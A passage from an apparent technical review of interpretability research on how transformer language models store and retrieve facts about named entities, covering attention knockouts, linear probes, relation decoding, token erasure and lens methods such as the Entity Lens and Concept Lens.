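| Nothing | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Only the last subject token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All tokens outside the subject | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Only the last prompt token itself | 39.4 | 46.7 |
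| Everything except the last subject token and the last prompt token | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Attention needs both the subject and the relation to extract the answer reliably. But stopping the last prompt token from attending to itself reduces extraction nearly as much as hiding the last subject token, so the last subject token doesn't stand out here as it did in the earlier knockout. About four prompts in ten still have an extraction event when the last subject token is hidden. In those cases, earlier subject tokens may supply enough information, or a relation token such as "is" may have copied information from "le" in a lower layer, which the researchers acknowledge their method doesn't prevent.

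Attention also does more than pass on the top-ranked token at the end of the name. In extraction events, the answer ranks first in the attention output, but its average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000 out of roughly 50,000 tokens. The hidden state may contain the answer in a form that the output layer doesn't pick up, or the attention head may do some of the lookup.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. Each head multiplies the hidden states it reads by a matrix, and Geva and colleagues calculated which output tokens the matrix promotes most strongly for each input token. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For instance, one head maps "iPod" to "Apple", and another maps the "van" in a Dutch name to "Amsterdam". These mappings are spread over 150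 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The calculation is rough because it uses the tokens' input vectors instead of the richer states that heads receive in practice. Still, a head that maps "iPod" to "Apple" doesn't need the rest of "iPod Classic" or an MLP that recognises the product.

These results complicate the proposal that middle-layer MLPs store the facts, because early MLPs and late attention heads seem to hold parts of them too. The heads do depend on enrichment, since extraction fell by up to 50% when the researchers fed them the subject's states from early layers.

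### Reading an athlete's sport

Geva and colleagues averaged over many relations, while Nanda and colleagues studied only one, the sport an athlete plays, in enough detail to say what the hidden state at the end of the name contains. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after one example about golf. All the athletes play baseball, basketball or American football. To reduce the number of lucky guesses, they chose athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

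A few attention heads at the last prompt token directly raised the correct sport's score, and they mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. Head 20 in layer 16 was the most important. Several of the others relied partly on what this head had written at that token.

The researchers multiplied this head's matrix by the model's output vectors for the three sports to get a linear probe, which needs no training because it is made entirely of the model's own weights. The probe identified the correct sport for 98% of the athletes when applied to the hidden state at the end of the name. When applied to lower layers, it was right about 90% of the time by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8.

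They also gave the model just the name, without a question or an example, and the probe did only slightly worse. So Pythia computes the sport by the time it processes the last token of the name, whether or not a question about it follows. This is better evidence than the attributes rate, because the probe tests for one particular fact and follows a route that the model itself uses. But it covers only one relation, with three possible answers.

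### Why the lookup did not reduce to single neurons

Nanda and colleagues had hoped to explain how the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 map an athlete's name to a sport. Their simplest hypothesis was that each relevant neuron acts as a logical AND for some set of athletes. The neuron would fire only when both tokens of one of those athletes' names were present, and would then add all the facts the model stores about that athlete.

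The five layers build on each other, rather than each working from the name's tokens alone. When the researchers replaced the signal from one MLP to a later one with its average, performance fell, especially for signals from layer 2.

The researchers also tested the prediction that the same neurons support every fact about a person. They found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, then removed neurons one at a time to see which facts it recalled less well. The neurons that mattered for one fact had almost no correlation with those that mattered for another. The exception was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

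A third test asked where the AND takes place. Let *E* be a neuron's average value for a given combination of first name and surname. The researchers computed

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael other}) + E(\text{other other})$$

This measure is zero if the neuron only adds up what each token contributes. For an AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for an OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Among neurons that directly supply head 20, the neuron's own nonlinear function created a median of about 23% of the total. Most of the response to the combination was therefore already in the neuron's input, so earlier neurons must have begun combining the tokens.

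This suggested another hypothesis, that the first MLPs scramble each name into an almost unique code and later ones look the code up. If this were strictly true, the scrambling layers would contain no readable information about sport. But a trained probe got steadily better across layers 2 to 6, with no sharp change. The MLPs did largely break up the simple sum of the two name tokens, so the hypothesis may be partly right, but the researchers found a partial version very hard to test.

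One neuron in layer 5 responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also fires on unrelated text, including the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", and many other neurons contribute to the answer.

They suggest the attempt failed because there may be little to find. A general rule has intermediate steps that a researcher can look for, but the pairing of names with sports is mostly arbitrary, and a model can learn arbitrary pairings in many ways that have no interpretable parts. They recommend treating these layers as a lookup table that assigns a vector to each known name, and studying what the vector contains instead of how the layers produce it. The argument is reasonable, but they may also have had too little data, with only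 1,500 facts for about 50,000 neurons.

More recent results on neurons in general are more encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split hidden states into many features, with only a few active at once. They use this to trace a model's computations neuron by neuron. Successfully tracing other computations wouldn't by itself refute the argument about arbitrary tables.

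### Contributions that add up

Geva and colleagues describe the relation as working like a query that selects one attribute from the subject's state. However, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that some parts of the model promote facts about the subject, including irrelevant ones, while others promote plausible answers to the question, whatever the subject. The model gives the correct answer because both groups promote it.

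Their method relies on the fact that each layer adds to the hidden state. Let *n* be the last prompt token and *u* the output vector for a candidate answer *o*. Apart from a final rescaling, the answer's score is a sum with one term for each component:

$$z_o \approx u_o \cdot h_{0,n} + \sum_l u_o \cdot a_{l,n} + \sum_l u_o \cdot m_{l,n}$$

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so each head's term splits again into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. Chughtai and colleagues made this split for 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B.

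The researchers use the term "subject heads" for attention heads that draw at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. These heads extract the same attribute regardless of the relation in the prompt, so one of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads depend mainly on the relation. After "is in the country of", they promote many countries without favouring the correct one. Average performance did not drop when the researchers replaced the outputs of the most important relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects. The MLPs at the last prompt token also promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

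Some invented scores for "The Colosseum is in the country of" show why this is enough:

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With the subject's contribution alone, Italy and Rome would tie at about 49% each. Adding the relation's contribution raises Italy to about 91%, because the model exponentiates scores when converting them to probabilities. Pythia 2.8B produced similar runners-up. Its top three answers, in order, were Italy, Albania and Rome for the Colosseum prompt, and France, Belgium and Paris for the Eiffel Tower prompt.

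The two accounts are more similar than they appear. Geva and colleagues found that hiding the relation reduced extraction, and they interpreted this as the loss of a query. The same reduction would occur in an additive model, because the right country would lose the support that distinguishes it from other facts about the building. The relation can also influence subject heads indirectly, by changing how strongly they attend to the name. Chughtai and colleagues do not try to measure how much each mechanism contributes, and they call their boundaries between heads somewhat arbitrary.

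The additive result mainly limits what the idea of a single location covers. Part of the evidence for "Italy" never passes through "Colosseum". Causal tracing leaves the relation's tokens intact, so it largely misses this part.

Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which read from both the subject and the relation. What these heads read from the relation's tokens often favours the correct answer too, so information about the subject has already spread to later positions. The team found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the clear separation between subject and relation heads in Pythia 2.8B may be partly due to its size.

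### Relations that a linear map can read

Head 20 finds an athlete's sport by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how many other relations work in such a simple way. For each relation *r* they looked for one matrix and one constant vector that take the subject's hidden state *s* to the representation of the object:

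$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

This is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant. The same *W* and *b* apply to every subject, so the map that takes the Space Needle to Seattle must also take the Eiffel Tower to Paris. The researchers measured faithfulness, which is how often the map gives the same answer as the full model. The map predicted GPT-J's behaviour well on most relations. Simpler versions did badly, including one that used the subject's state unchanged and one that only added a constant, so both parts of the formula are necessary.

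The map failed on some relations, such as which task a tool performs, and most clearly on company CEOs. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried was faithful more than 6% of the time. They conclude that the model does something more complicated here.

Landmarks in Paris presumably share a component that one matrix can find, but each CEO is usually tied to one company, so there is less shared structure for the matrix to use. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that a linear method could separate closely related attributes like "France" and "Paris", which the heads they studied often extract together.

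An affine map's success is stronger evidence about where an attribute is located than its failure. If the map recovers "Seattle" from the state at "le", the information is there and the rest of the model has little left to compute. If a map fails to recover a CEO's name from the company's last token, the name may still be there in a form that is harder to decode. The token may also hold only the company's identity, with later layers retrieving the name once the model has processed the question. In that case, recall would not happen at the last subject token for this relation.

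### Why training puts attributes there

After "The Space Needle", the next token is often a word like "is", and knowing the city hardly helps predict it. Since training rewards a model for predicting the next token, it isn't obvious why the model should work out "Seattle" at the end of the name.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied this problem in general. Training changes a model's weights along the gradient, which is the direction that reduces the prediction error. For the hidden state at any one layer and position, they split that gradient exactly into three parts:

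$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from predicting the next token at that position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the hidden state through attention. The shared part comes from every path that avoids this hidden state, but it still affects the state because the model uses the same weights at all positions.

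The three parts carry over naturally to factual recall, although Rofin and colleagues did not study it. In pre-caching, when the model has to predict "Seattle" after "downtown", the error travels back through attention to "le" and trains the early MLPs to write something about Seattle there. Sharing would help if, in other texts, a word that depends on the city comes right after the name. The weights would learn the association from those texts and apply it wherever the name occurs. Even direct learning may contribute, since "scored" is a more likely next word after Michael Jordan's name because he plays basketball.

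Their experiments show that training can produce features in these ways. In one toy task, the first part of each sequence is random, and the second part consists of tokens that most often followed "A" in the first. To do well, a model has to record at each early position whether the previous token was "A", although this doesn't help predict the next random token. This resembles recall because one layer computes information that attention collects later. When the researchers blocked pre-caching by stopping gradients from flowing back through attention to earlier positions, two-layer models failed to learn the task.

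They also trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to its representation of the board. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. For these, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), but the pre-cached (0.55 to 3.05) and shared (2.93 to 9.91) contributions were both positive. The model still represented these squares, but less accurately than those it needed to predict the next move. If language models represent facts the same way, attributes that rarely matter to the text after a name should be represented more weakly at the name's last token than attributes that often matter.

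In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching (preparing information early for use at later tokens) raised the average prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features worked about as well as before. So a model can learn simple grammar from predicting the next token alone, while some other aspect of coherent text depends on pre-caching.

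For finished models, Rofin and colleagues suggest removing a feature at position *i* and comparing how much the later predictions change with how much the next one does:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here *d* is the change in the predicted distribution for the token at a given position. They applied this to features in Gemma 2 2B and found that those with extreme values often concerned code or the formal structure of text. The same test on a "Seattle" feature at "le" would show whether the feature helps predict later tokens more than the next one, although *Q* describes only models close to the final one and so can't show how the feature arose.

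### Signals that a name is known

A prompt may also contain a name about which the model has stored no facts. If relation heads work as Chughtai and colleagues describe, they promote a list of countries even when the building in the question doesn't exist, so the model could produce a plausible answer without recalling anything about the building. A signal that separates known names from unknown ones would help prevent this.

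*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to study hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. It identifies a feature that, according to *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025), quantifies how much the model knows about an entity.

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler sign of the same distinction in their experiments on athletes. They paired every first name in their data with every surname and separated the known people from the unknown combinations. At the last token of the name, the MLPs produced larger output vectors for known people, starting as early as layer 1. Since both groups use the same first names and surnames, the difference probably reflects the combination more than the individual tokens. Whether a person is known is therefore a property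 of the whole name, and the model can't determine it from "Michael" alone.

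## How much of a span its last token holds

Pythia's hidden state at the last token of an athlete's name contains the athlete's sport and some sign of whether the model has learned facts about the person. Experiments seem to disagree on whether it still contains the name itself. Feucht and colleagues found that information about a name's tokens fades from the last token's hidden state within the first third of the layers. But when Morand and colleagues gave a model only the hidden state from that token, it could write out the whole name correctly for up to 65% of names.

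### What fades at the last token

Feucht and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" still encodes "Star". They trained linear probes to read nearby tokens from the hidden state at a single position. For position *t*, layer *l* and offset *i*, the probe computes

$$P(\text{token at } t+i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{l,i}\, h_{l,t}\right)$$

At an offset of 0, a probe predicts the current token, at −1 the previous one and at 1 the next. Each layer and each offset from −3 to 1 had its own probe. The probes trained on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web text, books and code, so they had no special training on names. The two models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, both have 32 layers, but Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large.

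The researchers then tested the probes on CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly, about 5,000 for each model. At the last token of the subject, the probes became much less accurate in the early layers at identifying both that token and the tokens before it. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of the subject, and tokens outside the subject showed no drop. The researchers found the same pattern for names and multi-token words from Wikipedia.

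The probes probably didn't fail at the last tokens of names because names were rare in their training data, since they should then have failed at the first and middle tokens too. Feucht and colleagues also counted how often their test sequences occurred in the training sample, and the median was zero for both names and other sequences.

When a subject had only one token, the probes could read the preceding token from it almost perfectly, better than at ordinary tokens. So the loss occurs at tokens that complete a span of several tokens, and being the subject of a fact is not enough to cause it.

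Feucht and colleagues left dates, percentages, quantities and other expressions with numbers out of their tests on Wikipedia names, because Llama-2 has a separate token for each digit and they thought it might combine digits differently from the pieces of a word. So their results don't show whether the last digit of a phone number loses information about the digits before it.

### Using the loss to find units

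If models lose token information mainly at the ends of units, the loss might reveal which sequences a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues built an erasure score for this purpose. Let δ(*t*, *i*) be the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probe at position *t* gives to the correct token at *t* + *i*. For a sequence of *n* tokens from position *p* to position *q*, the score is

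$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\left[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\right]}{2n+1}$$

The weight *w* is 1 if the token at *t* + *i* belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence scores highly if its positions lose information about one another but keep information about the preceding text.

"Calgary", which Llama-2 splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary", shows how the weights work. Suppose the drops are as follows (the numbers are invented):

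| Position | Itself | One token back | Two tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal | not used | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| g | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ary | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The formula selects the complete word, which has the highest score. The drops inside it add up to 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.9 and those outside it to 0.2, so its score is 1.7 / 7, or about 0.24. The sequence "g", "ary" scores 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, because the drop of 0.5 for "Cal" counts against it. "Cal", "g" scores zero because "g" has lost almost nothing.

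To divide a document into units, the researchers scored every possible sequence, then picked sequences from highest score to lowest, skipping any that overlapped one already picked. They ran this on 500 Wikipedia articles and collected the multi-token sequences that came up more than once.

For Llama-2-7b, this gave 1,808 sequences. Some were plausible units, such as "North Dakota" and "intermittently", and others were fragments, such as "enn State" and "0 Women". About 31% were complete words and 14% were named entities. Recall, the share of the articles' multi-token words or names that appeared among the sequences, was only 1.6% for words and 1.6% for names. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the 892 sequences were words or names, and recall was 0.1% or less. Many of its sequences were stock phrases such as "by per capita income", perhaps because its larger vocabulary contains more whole words.

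Low recall means that the score is a poor detector of individual words, but it doesn't contradict the probe results, which are averages over thousands of tokens. The rule that a sequence must appear twice probably causes some of the misses, since a rare word may occur only once in 500 articles.

The score also measures more than erasure. For a two-token sequence, it has five terms, and only two of them concern tokens inside the sequence. If the text before the sequence stayed equally readable, the score could be at most 2 / 5 = 0.4, but the two-token word "storm" scored 0.716. If the published scores follow the printed formula, the tokens before "storm" must have become much easier to read between layers 1 and 9, which raises the score just as losses inside the word do.

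### Writing the name back out

Morand and colleagues used the model itself to decode the hidden state at a name's last token. They inserted that state at the model's input, where a token's vector would normally go. They then placed a task vector after it, a single vector that prompts the model to write out the name. They trained only the task vector, using a different one for each layer they read from. They counted an attempt as correct only if the output matched the name exactly.

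The names came from news articles and had a median length of three tokens. Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3 each reproduced up to about 65% of them, with the best results from middle layers. Larger models generally did better.

In a second version, the model also received the text that the name came from, and Phi-2 reproduced 93%. This higher figure is weak evidence of how much of the name the hidden state contains, because the model can copy the tokens from the text. It needs only enough information from the hidden state to find the right span.

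As a control, the researchers trained new task vectors for random three-token sequences from the same texts instead of for the names. Each sequence ended at the end of a word.

| Span to reproduce (Phi-2) | From the hidden state alone | With the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequence | 9% | 19% |

Morand and colleagues conclude that models have mechanisms specific to entities, but part of the large gap has simpler explanations. About 13% of the names have only one token, while every control sequence has three. A name is also easier to guess from its ending than an arbitrary sequence is. Using only the last token's input vector, which contains nothing about earlier tokens, Phi-2 still produced the right name 33% of the time, so the layers up to the middle of the model add roughly 30 percentage points. In the version with the text, a random sequence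 has no natural beginning, so the model has to learn to count back three tokens.

The researchers also split the names by length and by how often they occur in the Pile. Frequency mattered more than length, though short names tend to be more common. A common name of several tokens can be nearly as recoverable as if it were a single token. Rarer names often can't be recovered from the state at the last token alone.

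A single vector has enough space to hold a rare name's spelling. In another experiment, Morand and colleagues started from random noise and optimised a vector until the model wrote a chosen name from that vector. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length. But models have little need to store the spelling in one vector while the name is still in the text and attention can reach it.

Some of Phi-2's errors suggest what the hidden state does contain:

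| Original name | Model's output | What the output preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | The city, under its current name |
| IGLS | GLIS | The letters, in the wrong order |
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber | The surname |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook | The nationality |

Exact match counts all four as failures. "Yangon" is the clearest example of a state that identifies the entity but doesn't preserve its original spelling. In "GLIS", by contrast, the pieces seem to be present but out of order.

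### Identity without spelling

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose that by layer 9, the hidden state at "Wars" contains a vector for the film series. That vector determines the previous token, so a probe trained on many mentions of "Star Wars" could learn to output "Star" whenever the vector appears. But Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on random text in which most of the test names never occurred. Such a probe can succeed on "Star Wars" only if the hidden state contains the same signal for "the previous token is *Star*" as it does in other text. If the model drops that signal and keeps the vector for the films, the probe fails.

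The rest of the model can still produce the name from that vector. The model had to produce "Star Wars" many times in training, so its weights map the films to the tokens of their title. Morand and colleagues use this mapping through the task vector. The spelling is then partly in the weights, and the hidden state supplies what the model needs to look it up. The weights contain no such mapping for a name that was rare in training, which fits the effect of frequency.

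The opposite mismatch also seems to occur, where a linear probe can read a signal that the model can't necessarily turn into text when it appears at the input. At ordinary tokens in the Llama models, a probe can still read the preceding token, yet Phi-2 could write out only 9% of random sequences. This comparison is loose because the studies used different models, and reproducing three tokens is harder than reading one.

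*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that identity survives. It tests whether hidden states group mentions by the entity they refer to. For example, "Georgia" can be a country or a US state, and one rugby team can appear as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". If the last token mainly encoded spelling, the two Georgias would be close together and the rugby team's two names far apart.

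The researchers took hidden states from the last token of each mention and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those for the same entity clustered apart from the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. For entities with several names, it rose from 0.30 to 0.81, then fell in later layers. The model scored only about 0.5 on a related measure when an entity's names were very different, as with the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

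Llama-2-7B is also one of the models in which Feucht and colleagues saw token information fade. Mentions of an entity clustered best around layers 6 to 8, within the range of layers over which the erasure score measures this fading. This fits the idea that the model replaces information about the tokens with a representation of the entity, although neither experiment shows that one change causes the other.

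Sakata and colleagues could separate the entities nearly as well with about 20 of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions as with all of them. They used the entity labels to choose these dimensions, so the 20 are the most favourable available. They also fed each sentence to the model twice and measured the second mention of the name, when the model had already read the words that follow it. The clusters therefore show what a model can represent at the end of a name once it has the full context, which it would not have on a first reading.

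The last token also carries information about an entity's type, such as whether it is a drug or a disease. In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) compared mentions of 20 entity types in several models. The signal was clearest in the value vectors of block 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, which hold the information that attention copies to later positions. Pairs of mentions with the same type were more similar than pairs with different types 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best figures for Gemma and Mistral were only 56% and 60%. These comparisons used no trained probe, so a low figure may mean only that other information in the vector obscures the type.

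### What averaging adds and removes

If spelling fades at the last token, the earlier tokens may help recover it. Morand and colleagues tested this by averaging the hidden states over all of a name's tokens:

$$\bar{h}_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=p}^{q} h_{l,t}$$

The average worked better than the last token alone, with or without the original text. At the input, before any layer has combined the tokens, Phi-2 reproduced 51% of names from the average and 33% from the last token's vector. The average contains every token but not their order, and in one case the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". In the middle layers, the last token alone reached 64%. Its state must therefore contain something that a plain sum of the tokens lacks, such as their order or the identity of the entity.

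The researchers also trained a linear map to clean up the hidden state before inserting it. This improved the output too, presumably by removing information about the surrounding sentence or strengthening the information the model needs to write the name.

Averaging or cleaning the hidden states made them worse for decoding relations. Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to train a linear map from landmarks to their countries, then had the model write out the result with the same task-vector method. With unaltered states from the last token, the model produced the right country 74% of the time.

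The result for averaging makes sense if the model adds facts mainly at the end of a name. The state at "Space" helps recover the string "Space Needle" but contains little about Seattle, so averaging it in dilutes the information that a relation map needs. The last token's state is therefore a better choice for finding a fact about the entity, though recovering the string works best with the states of all its tokens.

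### Names that the text does not contain

The same decoding method works at any position, including tokens that aren't part of a name. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. It extends the logit lens, which shows only single tokens. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to read words like "Marvel" from the end of "Iron Man".

They applied it to the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2. At "Lights", the output was "City of Lights" in layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" in layer 11 and "Paris" in layer 26. The state at "landmark" in the last layer produced "Eiffel Tower", which does not appear in the phrase.

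The Entity Lens sometimes outputs a name even when the state contains none. From the input vector for "The", it produced "U.S. News & World Report". Outputs from a version that also receives the text need even more caution. In the sentence "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", that version produced "Mandelbrot" at "latter", which Morand and colleagues take as a sign that the model has linked "latter" to Mandelbrot. But it also produced "Mandelbrot" from the input vector of "latter". That vector contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so in that case the name must have come from the text given to the lens.

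Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, try to avoid such guesses by separating the search for a phrase from the test of whether the hidden state matches it. Their method, Concept Lens, builds on the J-lens, which Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates how a small change to a hidden state would, on average, change the model's final-layer states at that position and later ones. It uses this estimate, a matrix *J*, to translate the state before applying the final normalisation *N* and the output matrix *U*:

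$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,N(J_l h_l)\right)$$

Outside tests of the J-lens have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens in every layer of GPT-2 small and in all but one layer of GPT-2 medium.

Like the logit lens, the J-lens lists single tokens. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence that describes a black hole without naming it and should end with "event horizon". In layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally be part of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

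Concept Lens first uses such tokens as clues. It gives the model the original sentence and one clue at a time, and asks it to complete a concept that begins with that token, which produces a list of candidates. At this stage the model may be working out the concept again from the sentence and the clue, so a candidate's presence on the list is no evidence about the original hidden state.

The second step provides that evidence. Concept Lens puts each candidate in a fixed prompt, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It takes the hidden states from that sentence, subtracts what they normally contain, and averages the results to get a vector for the candidate. It then translates this vector to the layer under study and measures how closely its direction matches that of the original state. It ranks candidates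 and single tokens together.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 incomplete sentences that each depend on an unnamed concept of several tokens. They counted a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a range fixed beforehand. The success rate averaged 36.6% across five models, and 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) introduced in *R-lens* to give clearer results in early layers. Template Lens, an earlier method that uses a fixed list of concepts, reached 21.7%.

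| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens | J-lens version, target supplied | Template Lens, target supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% | 80.8% |

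The last two columns show the results with the correct concept added to the candidates. Both methods then did far better, so most failures occurred because the candidates didn't include the right phrase. Template Lens's list contained only 25.7% of the targets, which capped its score. In the two largest models, it scored candidates almost as well as the J-lens version did.

A test with split words addresses more directly what a span's tokens become. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are normally single tokens and split each into two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They derived a vector from the pieces and looked for the closest match among the J-lens directions for the 500 whole words. The closest match was the right word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% when they averaged the directions for the two pieces. Concept Lens read these vectors from the sentence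 about France, so information about the combined word had reached positions well after its last token.

The researchers also tested whether changing these vectors changes the model's answer. They paired sentences about the same relation but different concepts, then removed the first concept's direction from the hidden state and added the second's. For example, replacing the black hole with another object might stop the model from answering "event horizon". With the J-lens and R-lens versions, the second concept's answer entered the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, compared with 1.7% to 4.8% for random directions. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, the original answer also dropped out. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest rates and Llama-3.3-70B the highest.

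Adding a strong enough signal for another concept might change the answer even if the model had never used the first one, so removal alone is the better test of whether the model used the first. When the researchers removed only the first concept's direction, the original answer stayed in the top ten in just 30% to 43% of trials. The models evidently relied on something along these directions, which supports the view that a single hidden state can represent a phrase of several tokens before the model has written any of it. However, the prompts were designed to require an intermediate concept, and Gong and colleagues note that a model need not represent the concept that a sentence implies.

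### Entities at later tokens

Some information about an entity also moves to the words and punctuation after its name. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, argue that very common tokens such as full stops, commas and "the", which they call function tokens, play a special role in this. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma2-9B to record which features were active at which tokens in about five million tokens of text. In layer 20, the ten most common tokens together activated 76% of the features, and the full stop alone activated 51%.

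These percentages partly reflect how common the tokens are. Zhang and colleagues counted a feature if a token activated it even once, and a full stop has many more chances to do so than "Tokyo" because it occurs in more contexts. Their examples better show what happens in a particular text. When they asked the model to name the capital of Russia in Chinese, a feature for Russia became active at "Russia" and again at later function tokens, including a newline. Replacing "Russia" with "UK" activated a UK feature at the same later tokens.

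They also changed the model's answers by activating features at the last newline of a prompt. When they activated the Russia feature there and asked where Mount Fuji is, the model answered "Russia", so the feature can influence the output. But the newline is at the end of the prompt, where the model computes the start of its answer, so the experiment doesn't show that function tokens earlier in a text have the same influence.

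In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied the full stops inside longer descriptions. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, and the researchers tried to read the traits from the hidden states at the full stops in layer 45 of 64.

They expected the model might encode the same trait differently for the character under description and for an earlier one. Their probe therefore has several linear classifiers, or slots, and learns which to use for each character at each position. For character *e*, the predicted distribution over traits is

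$$p_e = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^{T} h\right)$$

where *W* contains a slot's weights and α determines how much that slot contributes. The training data doesn't specify what any slot should represent.

One slot learned to read the current character's trait with nearly perfect accuracy, and another learned to read the previous character's trait. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so the model uses different directions for "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave". Accuracy was lower for characters further back, except for the first character, whose trait remained readable throughout.

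Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model uses this information for, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Replacing the hidden states in Bob's sentence with ones from a list where someone else came before Bob changed which character the model said came after Alice. Activating a conflicting trait in the prior-character slot also made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbouring characters. So the model uses the copy of Alice's information in Bob's sentence when it relates the two characters.

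When a model answers a direct question about Alice, it apparently doesn't use the copy of her trait in Bob's later sentence. The researchers asked whether anyone in the list was tall, then changed Alice's trait in the hidden states. Changing it in Alice's own sentence altered the answer, but changing the copy in Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The same was true when they asked for the tall character's name, even though a probe could have answered both questions from Bob's sentence. This supports the idea that a model looks up an entity at that entity's own tokens, even when the information is also available later. But the experiments replaced all the tokens in a sentence together, so they don't show whether the name, the trait or the full stop mattered.

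Models can make mistakes about who does what when a sentence has no separate token for linking each character to their action and its object. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and asked who does what with which. Because "food" comes after both names and both verbs, it is the first token where the model can link Alice to preparing food or Bob to consuming it. Qwen3-32B performed barely above chance, and several much larger models often failed. Most models were almost perfect when each statement had its own sentence.

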